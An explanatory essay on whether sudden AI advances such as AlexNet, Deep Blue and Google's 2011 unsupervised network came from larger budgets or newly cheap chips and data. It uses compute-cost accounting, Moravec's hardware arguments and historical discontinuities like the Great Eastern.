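# Larger budgets versus newly cheap resources as explanations of sudden AI advances

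## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

AI research sometimes advances in jumps, when one system does far better than anything before it. In 2012 AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two gaming graphics cards, beat its rivals in the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's lab DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest players using far more hardware than had been reported for any earlier Go program. In 2020 GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained for several million dollars, could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input.

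People explain sudden AI advances in two ways. The budget explanation is that a lab chose to spend far more than its predecessors had. The cheap-resource explanation is that chips or data the system needed had recently become cheap or free, so a team could do on an ordinary budget what nobody could have done a few years before. Most real cases mix the two, and the proportions matter for predicting where the next jump will come from. A forecaster who credits past jumps to spending will watch corporate budgets, while one who credits cheap resources will watch chip prices and look for hardware that nobody yet uses for AI.

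Comparing the two explanations requires measuring training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, researchers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁰ operations.

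OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* estimates the compute used to train AlexNet in two ways. The first is to count operations. The training set held 1.2 million images, the network went through all of them 90 times, and each image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times the work of running the network, because it also passes corrections back through the layers. The total is about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI checked this against the hardware, two GPUs running for five and a half days at a third of their rated speed, and got 0.0058. The two methods don't always agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

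Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates it by dividing a chip's peak speed by its price, then multiplying by the fraction of peak speed that real training reaches (assumed to be 35%) and by the time the owner uses the chip before replacing it (assumed to be two years). On those assumptions, a hypothetical $10,000 chip with a peak of 10¹⁴ operations per second would deliver about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so a petaflop/s-day would cost roughly $390.

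### Splitting the growth between money and prices

One identity connects all this:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

The compute used in a training run equals the amount spent on it divided by the price of computation. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show what caused an increase in compute, but it does mean that any increase must come from higher spending, lower prices, or both. If a new run uses 100 times the compute of its best predecessor, and the price of computation has halved since then, spending must have risen 50-fold.

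How much of the growth was money, then? Here plain percentages mislead. Take away the fall in prices and half of the new compute disappears. Take away the extra spending and 98% of it disappears. The two figures add up to 148%, which is no use as a division of credit. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithms give shares that sum to one:

budget's share of growth = ln(spending ratio) / ln(compute ratio)

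In the invented case that is ln 50 / ln 100, or 3.91 / 4.61, about 85%. Cheaper chips get the other 15%.

The split between higher spending and cheaper compute also holds up fairly well when the estimates are rough, at least for big jumps. With prices halved, suppose the new run used 200 times the compute instead of 100. Spending then rose 100-fold, and its share of the increase moves from 85% to 87%. The same error matters much more for a small jump. If prices halve, spending accounts for 50% of a fourfold increase in compute but 67% of an eightfold increase.

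Epoch AI's 2023 work does the same calculation by subtraction. Across notable systems from 2010 to 2022, training compute grew by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, and the price-performance of graphics chips grew by about 0.12. That leaves 0.58 for spending, slightly more than the 0.51 Epoch AI got by fitting a line to its cost estimates for 124 systems. By these estimates, roughly 70 to 85% of the growth in compute came from higher spending. This is an average over a dozen years, and the share could be quite different for any particular jump.

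The method works for other factors too. In a separate breakdown of the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that each year chips became 1.41 times faster, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69, and training time grew by a factor of 1.53. In logarithms, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in training compute. These factors don't separate cheaper resources from larger budgets, because none of them measures price. A faster chip usually costs more, and a longer run uses up more of the hardware's life.

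The identity leaves out data and algorithmic progress. A large, free collection of labelled images can matter as much as a cheap chip, but it never appears in a count of operations, so the role of data needs its own argument in each case. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less computation. OpenAI, in its later work on AI and efficiency, compared this to inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. In one of its examples, the Transformer, a newer network design, beat a design from three years earlier at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute.

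Where such a ratio exists, it can go into the split as a third factor. If the lab in the invented example also had methods four times as efficient, it had the equivalent of 400 times the old compute. The shares then become 65% money, 12% cheaper chips and 23% better methods. However, the ratio exists only for tasks the old method could do at all.

### What counts as the cost

"Dollars spent" has at least four meanings, and they can differ by a factor of twenty. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost $40 million. The second figure is the amortised cost, which is the part of the hardware's value that the run used up, plus electricity. In their model, a chip loses value because better ones keep arriving, and after a year it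 is worth about 72% of its price. A run of a few months therefore uses up only a small part of the cluster's purchase cost.

The cloud price, what the same chip-hours would cost to rent, was about twice the amortised cost on average because it includes the vendor's margin. It overstates what labs that own their chips spend. The gap can be much larger than twofold. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the cost of the final training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, as $35 million at public rental rates and perhaps $3 million at Google's internal cost.

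A project costs more than its final training run, because labs also run experiments, abandon failed attempts and train models they never release. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for the full development of a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and found that research staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total cost for four large models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had just published accounts in order to list their shares. These budgets cover everything a company explores, including work that feeds later models, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the 1.2 to 4 range. They do show that a final run can be a small part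 of the cost of learning how to do it.

Which explanation fits also depends on the chip used to price the computation. Jones (2020) estimated in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that a petaflop/s-day cost about $1,000 on the data-centre chips of the time and $25 on consumer graphics cards, but doubted that anyone could train a large model at the lower price.

When dividing an advance between larger budgets and lower prices, using the same cost basis throughout matters more than which basis is used. Cottier and colleagues found that costs at the frontier grew 2.4 times a year on the amortised basis and 2.5 times on both the cloud and the purchase basis, so the cost ratio between two runs is about the same on any of the three. But suppose the predecessor in the invented example is counted at amortised cost and the new run at purchase cost, with the same twentyfold gap between the two as for GPT-4.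 A 50-fold rise in spending then appears as a 1,000-fold rise, and the budget's share comes out at 150%. Press coverage makes this mistake easy because it tends to report the price of a whole cluster rather than the portion used for one model.

### Reallocation, and chips that nobody could use

Some jumps fit neither explanation well. Through reallocation, a company may decide to move hardware it already has, whether owned or rented, to a new use without increasing its total budget. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that most neural-network computing went into inference, the running of trained models, so companies could repurpose much larger fleets of chips for training if they saw a reason to. At amortised cost or cloud prices, such a training run looks like a huge increase in spending, but the company's total spending may not have risen, because another job got fewer chips.

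The term "overhang" has no agreed definition, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), a short post, recommends avoiding it or defining it each time. *Hardware overhang*, a page by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, uses the term for cases where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. Jones meant something broader, that people have been able to build transformative AI for a while and haven't noticed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term for the quick gains in capability that leading labs could make, mainly through bigger training runs, if they chose to and no rule stood in the way.

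Both explanations involve a stock of resources that could already support much stronger AI but that nobody yet uses for it. The stock can be chips in other people's computers, or it can be cash. For cash, the more exact term is spending headroom, which means how much further a lab could raise its budget before money or chip supply limits it.

The other awkward case is a new method that makes extra chips usable in a single run. Chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging results, and past some number, additional chips stop helping. According to OpenAI, large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 chips, and diminishing returns from splitting the data among more chips limited the value of larger runs. Labs then adopted much larger batches (the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment), other ways of dividing the work, and faster connections between chips.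 They bought more hardware, and their training runs grew.

In the accounting identity, all of that growth appears as spending. But a rich lab in 2015 could have bought the chips and gained little from them, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The identity can't settle this, because doing so requires asking what would have happened under different conditions.

### Three tests

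**Could an earlier team with the same money have done it?** This question tests the effect of money and prices only if we assume the earlier team knew the later method. Otherwise the answer is nearly always no, regardless of money or prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years, so the same budget five years earlier would have bought about a quarter of the compute. If that would have produced most of the result, cheaper chips were not the main cause. Sometimes no budget would have been enough, because no one made a suitable chip or no one had collected the data.

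**Could a poorer team have done it at the same date?** The evidence is usually what rivals did. Records of the largest runs are little help because, as Garfinkel notes in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, they describe only the best-resourced projects and leave out what a typical talented researcher had to work with. A cheap copy a year later doesn't answer the question either. Denain and Wu point out that followers can skip much of the exploration, because they can read the leader's papers, train on the output of its models, or simply know that the thing is possible. They therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so we don't know how much followers save.

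The two questions are most useful when answered together. If the rich earlier team could have produced the advance but the poor contemporary could not, the larger budget explains it. If only the poor contemporary could have, a newly cheap resource explains it. If both could have, the missing ingredient was probably an idea or someone willing to try. If neither could have, the advance required both recent prices and a large budget, and the logarithmic split is about the best available way to divide the credit between them.

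One test is whether the advance still looks sudden per dollar. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures suddenness in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity stood at 600 and had been rising by two units a year, and a new system reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years' worth of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything above ten years as substantial and above a hundred as large. The result depends heavily on the quantity chosen. Cotton gins could be measured by cotton per minute, cotton per worker or the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and a machine that is far ahead on one of these may be ordinary on another.

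Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gives an example from Atari games, which were then a standard benchmark. Brundage had forecast that the best median score across the games would rise from about 150% of a professional tester's score in 2016 to 300–500% by the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X scored 434%, but it used much more computing power than earlier entries. The best score Brundage could find using resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, so only about a quarter of the apparent gain remained at equal compute. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher Brundage consulted, said that comparing such results with older ones was more a matter of "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". Computing prices barely change in a year, so equal compute here means roughly equal spending, and Ape-X's lead came largely from a bigger budget.

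If a leap still appears when progress is measured per dollar, it is harder to explain, because it could come from better methods or cheaper resources. The ordinary decline in chip prices can't produce it, because that decline is gradual. Cheaper resources can cause a jump only if something else happens suddenly, such as a team switching to a kind of chip that other industries had already made cheap, or a new dataset appearing. Even then, the jump may not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts calculates how many years the progress would have taken at the previous rate and subtracts the years that actually passed, so a century's worth of progress arriving at once after a century of stagnation doesn't count. A field that ignores falling prices for ten years and then catches up in one can return exactly to its old trend line, even if the catch-up surprises people in the field.

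## Before 2012: steady budgets and falling prices

For half a century before AlexNet, the compute used to train AI systems grew about as fast as computers got cheaper. In 2019 OpenAI extended its compute figures back to the perceptron of 1959, an early learning machine. It found that training compute doubled roughly every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. Many old papers omit details of the computers used, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

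Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted a line to 19 well-known systems from 1952 to 2010. Compute per training run rose from about 30,000 operations to 200 trillion, doubling every 21 months (the 95% range is 17 to 29). The sample is small, and Sevilla and colleagues expect that a larger one would give a slightly longer doubling time, because papers on small experiments are easier to find for later years, so most of the added systems would be small and late. The ten systems that set compute records when they appeared give a similar doubling time of 20 months.

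The 21-month doubling in training compute is close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistor counts aren't prices, though, and separating the effect of spending from that of cheaper computing requires price data. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. A 21-month doubling is growth of 48% a year. Since compute equals spending times compute per dollar, spending per training run must then have shrunk by about 5% a year. Given the uncertainty in the doubling time, the annual change could be anything from 5% growth to a 14% decline. The two periods don't quite match, but budgets probably grew little, if at all, and falling prices can account for essentially all of the growth in compute.

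OpenAI also looked for the "AI winters", the periods when funders lost interest in the field, and found little trace of them in the compute data. This is only weak evidence that budgets were steady, because the data include just ten papers from before 2012, about one every five years, and each estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten. Budgets could have tripled for five years and then collapsed without showing up in the data. OpenAI attributed the slow trend to limits on how much compute anyone could use and how much they were willing to spend, but its data can't separate the two.

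### Moravec's thirty-year freeze

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already offered an explanation of why AI researchers spent so little on computing. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that matching the retina, whose job computer-vision programs can roughly imitate, takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take around 100 million MIPS. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec expected their successors to reach the required speed within a decade.

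Moravec didn't expect anyone to use supercomputers for AI. He argued that physicists needed them for simulations that nothing else could run, and that nobody would use one to imitate a single person when human labor was plentiful and cheap. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable", he wrote, which meant waiting until brain-scale hardware cost about $1,000, probably in the 2020s.

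Moravec's account fits this. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence because the field seemed promising. After the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, the US government kept funding AI, mostly for fear of another surprise like Sputnik, but it paid for machines costing a few million dollars instead of the very largest. Military research money ran out after 1970, and labs made do with ageing PDP-10 computers for most of the decade. In the early 1980s a group might buy a Vax for $100,000, a few years later a Sun workstation for $10,000, and by 1990 a personal computer for $1,000. All of these machines ran at roughly 1 MIPS.

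Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs got almost none of that gain. More researchers were sharing modest budgets, so the gain went into cheaper machines for more people. Once a 1 MIPS computer cost $1,000, researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so further price falls gave their programs more computing power. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and Moravec credited this increase with the sudden success of programs that could read text, recognise speech and drive cars.

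On the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, training compute grew about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while Moravec saw no growth over the same period. Both can be right, because Moravec measured the speed of the machines researchers used, and Sevilla and colleagues counted total operations, which also depend on how long a machine runs. Their line puts a 1960 training run at about 700,000 operations, less than a second's work at 1 MIPS, and a 1990 run at about 80 billion, nearly a day's work. (A floating-point operation could take many instructions on those computers, so the real times were longer.) Few people in 1960 could have kept a multimillion-dollar machine busy all day with one experiment, whereas in 1990 anyone with a workstation could leave it running overnight. If this explanation is right, cheaper hardware gave learning systems longer runs before it gave them faster machines.

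### Could the field have pooled its money?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out a weakness in this account. If computing power set the pace, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? Moravec replied that AI had never had the money, and that everything it had spent on computers over the decades wouldn't have bought one serious supercomputer. He said that moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have given them 100 times as much power, "about a seven year advantage", but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's own logic, the favoured 1% would have come out ahead even after such a cut. Moravec conceded that in extreme cases something other than computing power would become the bottleneck.

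The seven years come from Moravec's assumption that the price of computing halves every year. At that rate, prices take about 6.6 years to fall a hundredfold, so a project with a hundred times the usual budget can use a given amount of computing that much earlier. If prices halve only every 21 months, the head start grows to nearly 12 years.

Hanson's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had followed computer speed (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting recognition) because they thought speed was the limit there. They had gone into fields where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program. Moravec replied that they had been wrong about intelligence, but that doesn't show that faster machines would have helped them.

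Lack of money was only part of the reason for the freeze. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, one of AI's founders and Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were already good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's own forecasts relied on more computing power, and they changed as hopes of big funding faded. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme that would wire together a million microprocessors in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he hoped that in about 20 years there would be a supercomputer like those in the weapons labs. By the mid-1980s that looked unlikely too, so he plotted the falling cost of computing to predict when a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough.

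### Deep Blue, the exception

Chess programs did get big machines. Moravec estimated that a good chess computer earned its sponsor millions of dollars of free advertising, and since 1960 IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel had all lent hardware or other support. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, describes the machine in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). Thirty ordinary IBM processors handled the early part of each search and passed the rest to 480 custom chips, which together examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so Hsu rated the machine at about 8 trillion operations a second. Moravec assumed 16,000 instructions per position and got 3 million MIPS, or 3 trillion instructions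 a second. Even the lower figure is 6,000 times what an ordinary AI program had in 1998.

Much of that came from specialisation. Hsu estimated that a single chip did the work of a computer running 100 billion instructions a second, because its circuits did nothing except play chess. Special hardware had a poor record elsewhere in AI. Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 million instructions a second from it. The workstation on Moravec's desk already ran 20 million. Chess was an unusually good target because its rules are fixed and its search splits easily into pieces.

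IBM could also have built a much faster machine. Its supercomputer line already included a model with over 4,000 processors, and Hsu thought that anyone willing to pay could build a chess computer more than 100 times faster without better chips. But his team put chess knowledge ahead of speed for the 1997 rematch, forgoing software work that could have made the machine two to four times faster. They did so because in the 1996 match Kasparov had been level after four games, found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two.

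### A modern program on old machines

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether a better program could have done the same on cheap hardware. It reports 10,000 simulated matches of Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. The post slows a copy by limiting the number of positions it can examine, then matches each limit to a computer speed and each speed to the year when such a computer was on sale. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850 on chess's Elo rating scale, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a home-computer chip from 1994, runs at 70 MIPS.

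*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a follow-up by the same author, uses Stockfish's measured speed on real old computers instead of general MIPS figures. This moves the date when the hardware was ready from 1994 to 1997. Programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2006, roughly nine years later. The new figures also imply that Stockfish 8 needs only about 80,000 positions per move to play at that level, while Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion. The two programs do different amounts of work per position, so the comparison is inexact.

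In 1997, a champion-level chess machine could have come from IBM's hardware running the methods of the day, or from an ordinary PC running methods nobody had yet found. Everyone else had to wait about nine years for the level of play IBM bought, although programs improved over those years as well as hardware.

The experiment kept memory constant, which is unrealistic for very old machines, and its author thinks the matching of speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. Adapting the program to old hardware might also have improved its results. The comparison with Kasparov relies on ratings from games between programs, which may not match human ratings. Neural-network chess programs do worse on slow machines, and some wouldn't run on them at all, so the result may not apply to the kind of AI that came later. It's also unclear whether anyone could have written Stockfish 8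 in 1997. Its developers test changes by playing large numbers of fast games, which would have taken far longer on 1997 computers, and some of the better methods may have needed cheap compute to find.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the third post in the series, measures the contribution of methods more directly. Between 2013 and 2021, good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The 2013 version needed 32 times the compute to match the 2021 version. Splitting the combined gain by logarithms, as with budgets and prices, attributes about 38% to hardware and 62% to better methods. The post instead divides up the rating gain and attributes 30 to 50% of it to hardware. All the games were fast, and slower games might give a different split.

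### The Great Eastern and other leaps

Technologies outside AI have sometimes jumped ahead by much more than nine years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in areas such as bridges, explosives and superconductors, and measures each advance by how many years early it came. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts are roughly an upper limit on how common jumps are. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, caused by 63 events. Only ten events put a technology more than a century ahead of a trend clear enough to trust. Ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 showed no jump of ten years or more, but they cover only programs on ordinary computers, which excludes Deep Blue.

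Some of the ten discontinuities seem to have come from larger budgets. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram. AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though its evidence there is weak. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, had a different cause. Aircraft had been getting faster for years but lacked the range to cross the ocean, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped once they had it.

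The clearest case of a leap that someone chose to make is the SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship launched in 1858 and about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. It had an innovative iron hull, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) attributes its size to some mixture of new technology and poor financial decisions. As far as Katja Grace, who led the study, could tell, the ship was built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Its first voyage to America took in $120,000, when its owners had expected $700,000. They ran it at a loss for years before selling it, and it was later used to lay telegraph cable.

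The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of trend in tonnage and 407 years ahead in weight by the usual method. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. That seems reasonable, since three years before the Great Eastern the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

A more serious doubt is whether ship size was growing exponentially, as the 400-year figures assume. The warship data fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, here around 1869. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 years early in tonnage and 13 in weight. Those are about the largest values the method could have given, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size by 1869. In fact, nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

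## Two gaming cards: AlexNet in 2012

AlexNet was a far smaller project than Deep Blue or the Great Eastern. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it for the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The Toronto team's error rate was 15.3%, and the next-best team's was 26.2%.

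The winning error rates in 2010 and 2011 were 28.2% and 25.8%. At that pace of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet's one-year gain would have taken a little over four years. That is a big jump for a contest, but it is well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts counts as a substantial discontinuity. The estimate is also weak, because it rests on a trend between only two results.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Researchers had trained such networks since the late 1980s. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the contest's 1.2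 million images got 18.2%, still far ahead of the rivals. OpenAI later estimated that training this single network took about 470 petaFLOP (4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations) and used that as the baseline for measuring a 300,000-fold rise in compute.

### What the cards cost

The team used two GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The ordinary version, with half the memory, launched at $499 (NVIDIA, 2010). Softpedia's *EVGA Launches 3GB GeForce GTX 580 and Superclocked Model* lists EVGA's 3-gigabyte card at $589.99, and TechPowerUp's *MSI GTX 580 Lightning Extreme Edition* estimates $600 for MSI's. Two cards therefore cost about $1,180, not much more than the $1,000 personal computers that Moravec's colleagues were using in 1990.

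Training AlexNet once cost roughly $15 in depreciation and electricity, not counting the computer that held the cards. If the cards had a useful life of two years, a run of five and a half days used up 0.75% of it, worth $9. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use for modern chips gives $6 instead. Each card could draw about 244 watts, so electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $6.

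The contest entry cost more than that, since it needed seven networks, and the team must have run many experiments it never entered. But even running both cards without a break for a year would have used up about $590 of hardware and $430 of electricity. The researchers' time was surely worth many times more.

Nobody seems to have recorded what the rival teams spent on computing. They can't have spent much less than AlexNet's team did, so the budget's share in the logarithmic split is close to zero.

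### A thousand machines against three

Google ran a much more expensive experiment at about the same time. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion parameters, which learned by compressing and then trying to rebuild each of 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network was too big for one machine, so the team split it across 169. Five copies trained on different fifths of the data and exchanged results through central servers.

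The researchers wanted to know whether a network could learn to recognize faces without being told which pictures contained them. They tested how well each unit's output distinguished faces from other pictures. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face". When they removed pictures containing faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

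In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment at Stanford with gaming cards. Each machine held four GTX 680s, the successor to AlexNet's card.

| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues, small system | Coates and colleagues, large system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,000 machines, 16,000 cores | 3 machines, 12 cards | 16 machines, 64 cards |
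| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Best face-detecting unit | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Reported hardware cost | about $1 million | about $20,000 | none reported |

The prices come from The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which took them from *Wired*. The Register gives $20,000 as the price of the system that trained the 11-billion-parameter network, which can't be right, because the 64 cards alone would have cost $32,000 at their launch price of $499. The $20,000 does fit the three-machine system, whose cards cost about $6,000. The $1 million for Google also looks low, since it works out to only $1,000 for each 16-core machine.

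If the reported prices are right, Stanford's hardware cost a fiftieth as much as Google's. With the hardware amortised over two years, Google's run cost about $4,100 and Stanford's about $55, a ratio of 75. Google probably also reallocated machines it already had, because a company with data centres doesn't need to buy a thousand machines for a three-day experiment.

Cheap chips explain only part of the saving. Twelve cards replaced 16,000 cores, or about 1,300 cores per card. In tests on an older card, the GTX 280, a graphics card was at most about 70 times as fast as a two-core processor, so it did the work of perhaps 140 cores. Even if the GTX 680 was three times as fast as the GTX 280, a factor of about three remains unexplained. Some of it must come from how Coates and colleagues at Stanford connected their machines. Google's cores spent part of their time waiting for one another, while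 the Stanford team used InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers. They calculated that sending 250 million parameters over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a card needed only milliseconds per image to work out how to adjust them. They also trained the network one stack of layers at a time, so the two runs may not have done the same amount of arithmetic.

The software was also hard to write. Their first version of the main calculation ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They fixed this by changing the network slightly, so that groups of neighbouring units took their input from the same patch of the image and the card could handle them as one block.

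The Stanford team could follow Google's method, since Andrew Ng worked on both projects and Quoc Le, who led the Google one, helped Stanford reproduce it. They had not been waiting for new hardware. In their own speed tests, an overclocked GTX 580 slightly outperformed the GTX 680 on the calculations that mattered, and the GTX 580 went on sale in November 2010, a year before Google's result. A team that knew the method could probably have built the three-machine system, with somewhat less memory per card, before Google ran its experiment.

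Google's money still let its engineers get the result first, on ordinary machines, without having to program graphics cards. Neither budget bought a better way to use the computing power. Stanford's 11-billion-parameter network was worse than its small one at detecting faces, bodies and cats, and Coates and colleagues said they hadn't yet found a combination of algorithm and architecture that benefited from the extra size.

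### Why not in 2009?

Even with $1,180 to spend, doing this before 2007 would have been difficult, because programming a graphics card meant expressing the calculation as a set of drawing operations. A few people trained small neural networks this way in 2005 and got modest speedups. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a language much like C, which made cards built for games practical for other arithmetic.

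Researchers quickly began training neural networks on graphics cards. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used one GTX 280 to train networks of up to 100 million parameters. The comparable networks they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. For a network of 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a two-core processor took more than a day. They thought slow ordinary processors had been pushing researchers towards small models and datasets.

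Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) suspected that nobody had trained deep networks for long enough with plain back-propagation, the standard method of passing corrections back through the layers. Many researchers thought that such networks didn't work well. For *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, the group trained a network with 12 million parameters for 114.5 hours on one GTX 280. It got an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the previous best was 0.39%, from a more complicated method. The card was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. They concluded that hardware progress might matter more than progress in algorithms. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), from the same Swiss group, reported beating every published method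 on MNIST with several networks voting together.

The 2010 digit network already combined cheap chips, an old algorithm and long training. AlexNet took 264 card-hours, only 2.3 times as many as the digit network, though on faster cards, and the two projects cost nearly the same. The biggest difference was the data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, each 28 pixels square, and the Swiss group had to keep distorting them to give the network new examples. ImageNet had 1.2 million photographs.

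Memory also mattered, because AlexNet's size depended mostly on how much the cards could hold, so the team split the network across two of them. The GTX 280 used in 2009 had 1 gigabyte, so matching the Toronto team's 6 gigabytes would have taken six cards. That was affordable but would have been awkward, since Coates and colleagues found that it was hard to use more than four to eight cards in a single machine. The 3-gigabyte GTX 580 made the job much easier, but it came out only after the ordinary version launched in November 2010.

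AlexNet might have needed only one card. OpenAI estimates that a similar image network, described in the 2013 paper *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained on a single GTX 580 for 12 days and used about 530 petaFLOP, slightly more than AlexNet.

That leaves a gap of perhaps one or two years between the parts becoming available and someone putting them together. The Toronto team also introduced, or at least popularised, some new methods. The network's units used a simpler response function that made training several times faster, and the team used dropout, which switches off random units during training to stop the network from memorising the pictures. It is hard to say how much of the gap came from the need for those methods and how much from nobody having tried.

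### Who paid for ImageNet?

One could object that AlexNet only looks cheap because someone else paid for the expensive part, the dataset. Fei-Fei Li's group, at Princeton and later Stanford, published ImageNet in 2009 after collecting pictures from the web and paying nearly 50,000 workers to check them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The money came from the group's research funds, not from the teams that later entered the ImageNet contest.

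The total cost of labeling the contest's 1.2 million training images isn't well documented, so we can only estimate how much it might matter. If each image cost ten cents in wages, counting rejected pictures and repeated checks, the labels would have cost $120,000, a hundred times the price of the two cards. A team that had to buy both itself would have spent 99% of its money on labels, and AlexNet would look like quite a large project by academic standards.

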